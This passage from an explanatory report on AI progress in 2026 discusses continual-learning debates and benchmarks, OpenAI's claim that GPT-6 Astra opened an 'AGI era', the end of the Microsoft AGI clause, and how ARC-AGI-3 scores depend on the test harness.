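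Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply appears below Patel's essay, agreed with much of it, including the rough date of 2032 for dramatic change, but disagreed about whether machines need a new kind of learning. He guessed that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need far more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought simple extra training would fix the models' problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had turned this into an easy feature because other improvements were more valuable. In software, he said, models usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, not because they couldn't learn.

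That last claim has held up well. Models have since improved greatly on ARC-AGI-2 and on METR's measure of task length, without learning after release the way people do.

An *AI 2027* co-author also replied, and expected flexible learning by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. The co-author expected the early versions to be clumsy, with developers adding a round of training on real work every week, then every day.

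Researchers inside the companies were divided too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

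In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also argued, in a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that AI companies' spending on training models to use web browsers and Excel is pointless if models will soon teach themselves on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't near. This dilemma is too simple, because a company with customers today might sensibly pay for Excel training even if it expected the need to vanish in two years.

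### Tests of learning in 2026

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a model learned anything along the way, because it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score without}}$$

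A system that scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of a possible 100, has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

One of the six tasks has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its labels are cryptic, and it lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The system can make up to 15 queries per question to explore the database, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. A good learner works out the conventions early and then needs only one or two queries per question. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

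The best system gained 25.4%. It was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of everything so far and no special memory. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it kept up to date. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Asawa and colleagues often saw models form a wrong belief early and stick to it even when the feedback contradicted it. People do that too, but an employee who kept using last month's price format would soon be corrected.

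Other research agrees that notes are an unreliable substitute, so Patel's complaint about lost explanations apparently reflects a wider problem. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found none that worked well in every setting, while keeping a long context remained highly competitive. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rewriting the model did worse with them than with no notes.

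The most realistic test, *Continual Learning Exam*, came in October 2026. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer looks after an older processor design. The first assignment is to list the later bug fixes that matter to the company's chips. The other four use that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, get security approval and write a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and it fails an assignment if it misses a single requirement.

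The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores include one chance to revise after feedback, which typically added about five points. They are low partly because the assignments are hard. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent could fail the first assignment before there was anything to learn. The pass rate is therefore a weaker measure of learning than the gain that Asawa and colleagues measured. However, their test used models from before the summer of 2026, so neither result is enough to establish how well the newest models learn.

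The weights stayed fixed in all 17 systems, but products have changed since Patel's essay. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex save memories and reusable instructions called skills, and the agent helps decide what to keep. This is the early, partial version of continual learning that Patel expected, and it falls far short of the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted for 2026.

### Whether this is still the main gap

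Many prominent researchers still put continual learning at or near the top of the list of abilities that current systems lack. In February 2026 Hassabis named it first, ahead of long-term planning and consistency. A month earlier, according to Fortune (2026), he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary agent also lacked continual learning, since it could download a chess engine but not learn a skill by itself.

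Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and reports his estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He has a commercial interest in these claims, and a cure that works in small networks may not work in the largest ones.

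Even if a system never forgot anything, that might not be enough, because it could still learn very slowly. The imaginary Ledger could update its weights every night and still need fifty thousand games to learn a card game that a child picks up in a few rounds. An employer who has to show a new assistant each task thousands of times will hire a person instead. Greenblatt expected developers to largely make up for slow learning by training one model on far more experience than any person could have, then running many copies of it. That could work well for accounting, which millions of people do in similar ways, but less well for Patel's work, because a model would have only his one podcast to learn from.

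## OpenAI's "AGI era" statement about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Gizmodo reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2026, but said in July of that year that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow. Neither remark was about a particular model, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more specific when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

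### What Brockman said

Brockman spoke at a briefing for reporters, and outlets quoted slightly different parts of his remarks. He granted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He expected that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* quotes him adding, "I think it might be about this model." Constantin (2026), relaying a Washington Post report in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, writes that Brockman left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified, and then said, "I think we're there."

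A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Android Authority concluded that he had stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

That seems right, because Brockman gave a spoken opinion without saying which definition of AGI he meant. Constantin's article adds OpenAI's looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", but not as part of the quotation. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and doesn't call it AGI.

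His claim is also very hard to refute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive all at once but now thought it had arrived gradually. If AGI arrives gradually and each reader picks the threshold, no test result could show that he was wrong. Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. He also correctly predicted that the headlines would leave out the hedges.

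### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The reporter's question made sense because a declaration of AGI could once have deprived Microsoft of valuable commercial rights. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the clause's successive wordings. In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI.

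A contract like that needs a more precise definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the two companies' 2023 agreement, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems capable of earning the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers could check whether a system met this definition, but it measures commercial success more than intelligence. A system that could learn any job in a day might never meet it if competitors offered something similar for free.

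In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights ran until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped all these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI agreed to keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman's answer in September supports that reading.

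After the change, OpenAI could no longer escape its obligations by declaring AGI too early, which removed one reason to distrust such a claim. But the change also meant that Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without a panel having to check whether it had begun.

### Huang's post and Altman's dismissal

On the Monday after the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, omitting all of Brockman's qualifications. Nvidia is OpenAI's partner and also sells graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI models. OpenAI had just trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run so far. Customers who believe that a run of that size produces AGI have a reason to order more chips, which gives Nvidia a financial interest in the claim. Huang's post contains no argument that could offset this interest.

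Altman, by contrast, had recently told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports. But Siegler noticed that Altman and Brockman were both already presenting the launch as a moment people would look back on as AGI's arrival. If Altman was right about the term, reporters could learn very little about Astra from Brockman's welcome, and the evidence has to come from what the model can do.

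### Computer use and mathematics

Brockman singled out computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen as a person would. He said Astra could fill in forms, work through spreadsheets and navigate websites, often faster than any person. In OpenAI's demonstration video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. Forlini called the demonstration seamless, "albeit staged".

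This ability matters for the charter's definition of AGI because much paid work happens on a computer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks that gives partial credit, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, so Astra's lead over its competitors was small. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

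Other evidence about paid work was missing or unfavourable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra had gained about 80 Elo points over Sol on long knowledge-work tasks but lost roughly as many on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. An 80-point deficit means that Sol would win about 61% of direct comparisons. On the firm's general index, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI because of its breadth therefore needs a reason why Fable 5.1 did not already qualify two days earlier.

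Astra's mathematical results are more impressive. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the released o3 scored about 10% overall in April 2025. It also produced new results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

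Nobody could have copied these results from a textbook, and very few people could have found them. But reasoning models are unusually easy to train on mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would do jobs where nobody can say exactly what a correct result would be.

Small differences in the launch table call for caution. According to The Next Web, Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. It changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most such scores vary by a few points from run to run. That is plausible, but it would also make a two-point lead weak evidence that one model is better than another.

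### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Brockman also boasted about ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's test, which came out in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

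Suppose a game opens with a blue square, two orange blocks, a wall with two notches and a green bar along the bottom. The player presses a key and the blue square moves up. When the square touches an orange block, the block starts to move with it. After ten moves the green bar is half its original length, so it probably counts down the moves remaining. The player tries pushing a block into a notch, where it sticks. The level ends when the second block goes in, and the player learns only then what the goal was. The next level might keep these rules and add a patch of floor that reverses the controls.

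A model receives the frames as text, with no instructions except that it is playing a game and should win. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried not to make the games resemble existing ones. They built 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and work differently.

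Scoring depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

$$S = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first try. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 40 gets about 6%. ARC Prize stops a run that reaches five times the human median, and it limits the bonus for using fewer actions than people. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

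Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40%, while one who finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. The total score is therefore not the share of games that a model can solve.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but a figure well below 100% is reasonable to expect because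 the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. ARC Prize still thought machines that could adapt efficiently enough to make major innovations were "well outside our reach". Six months later Astra had nearly reached the maximum score in one of the two ways ARC Prize tested it.

### Why Astra has two scores

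A harness is the software around a model in a test. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with two of them, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every level of reasoning effort. These are four of the six, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
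|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ mainly in how much earlier information they keep available to the model. As OpenAI described it in July, the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only its written replies and a record of recent frames and moves. Once this record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record can hold only about 40 frames, and a single late level can take a person 50 actions.

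The Provider Adapter uses two settings that OpenAI offers to any developer. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when space runs out, so that less of it is lost. OpenAI had argued for both in July, after Sol scored poorly. The two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish scores both with and without such settings.

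It is unclear how much each setting contributes to Astra's score. With reasoning effort at "none", the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the game's history probably explains much of the gain. Under the standard harness, Astra made up for some of the loss by writing itself dense notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction.

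The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI printed the two scores side by side and explained the difference in a footnote. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison, later called 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like version. That is still an eightfold rise in two months. The memory settings don't account for the rest of the gap, since Sol had scored only 38.3% with them, and on easier games.

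With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This was the more surprising result, because ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. But the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

Other developers caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Faisal notes that OpenAI's perfect score came with a provider adapter. Mowshowitz's November reviews of the two models give their scores under the standard harness:

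| Model | Standard harness | Higher score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 is ahead by almost nine points with one harness and behind by two with the other, so even a ranking of the models on these games depends on the harness.

### Whether the harness is part of the system

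ARC Prize explained in March that it uses a minimal harness because a developer who has seen some of the games can write software that does part of the thinking in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a Duke University harness in which people had included the right strategy for that game. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

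Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went much further with a harness called Schema. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With Schema, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%. Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly at higher effort and kept the better score, which helps raise the total. But if a harness can raise a model's score that much, a high score alone doesn't show that the model could have worked out how to approach the games on its own.

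The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no advice about games. It lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as every human tester could. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had to rely on notes would also do badly, and nobody would judge their intelligence by that result. The adapter doesn't supply a code interpreter, and the testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. The 99.9% is therefore the fairer of the two figures for comparing the model with people.

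It also fits OpenAI's definitions of AGI, which are about systems and don't require all the ability to be in the model's weights. So a harness should count if it comes with the product and works the same way on tasks its designers never thought about. By that rule, OpenAI's memory settings are part of the system, but software written to beat ARC-AGI-3 is not. Schema is a borderline case, because writing down rules and testing them is a good method for many problems, but its makers developed it for these games.

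ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard score too. It believes a future AGI should manage under those conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. That skill is useful in long jobs, and Astra, which scored 62.7%, had not mastered it. However, the average person may score lower than Astra, if OpenAI's estimate of 48% on the easier public games is about right.

Even if the 99.9% score is accepted, there is a large gap between playing these games and being AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as extending to any skill that a human can learn, while ARC-AGI-3 covers a few dozen small games with fixed rules and a definite end. The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." ARC Prize had warned before Astra that a perfect score would not prove that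 a system was AGI.

The adapter also does not give Astra the continual learning that Patel and Hassabis found missing, because playing a game does not change the model's weights.

### What Walsh, Johnson and Legg would accept

AI researcher Toby Walsh, who judges Astra by whether it matches all human cognitive abilities, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI, "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". He doubted that any single test could ever be enough, given the word "general". He was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

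Walsh's bet suggests that he would change his mind if a long and determined search for childish tasks that Astra fails found nothing. Chollet's criterion for AGI works in much the same way. But Walsh only predicted a failure and gave no example. His general point about the test is stronger than the bet, because it holds even if Astra is better at childish tasks than he expects.

Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation researcher who criticised OpenAI's definitions, called AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She would want the terms of the comparison settled first, including how much memory and scaffolding a system may use, before anyone looked for a way to measure it. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate her complaint. They differ by 37 points because of a condition that most headlines didn't mention.

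She goes too far in one respect. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. If so, nobody can show that Astra falls short either, and she can conclude only that Brockman's claim has no clear meaning.

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI, Legg means a system that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks that people can typically do, a much lower bar than outperforming experts. He would presumably accept good results across a wide range of such tasks as evidence of minimal AGI, provided no ordinary ability was missing.

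Legg published his 65% forecast twelve weeks after Astra's launch, so he evidently did not think Astra met even this lower standard. He also left about a one-in-three chance that no system would meet it by the start of 2028. He works for a competitor and might be slow to credit OpenAI with meeting it first. But his forecast implies that he did not think his own company's models had met it either, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which had scored 99.1% on ARC-AGI-3 two weeks before the forecast.
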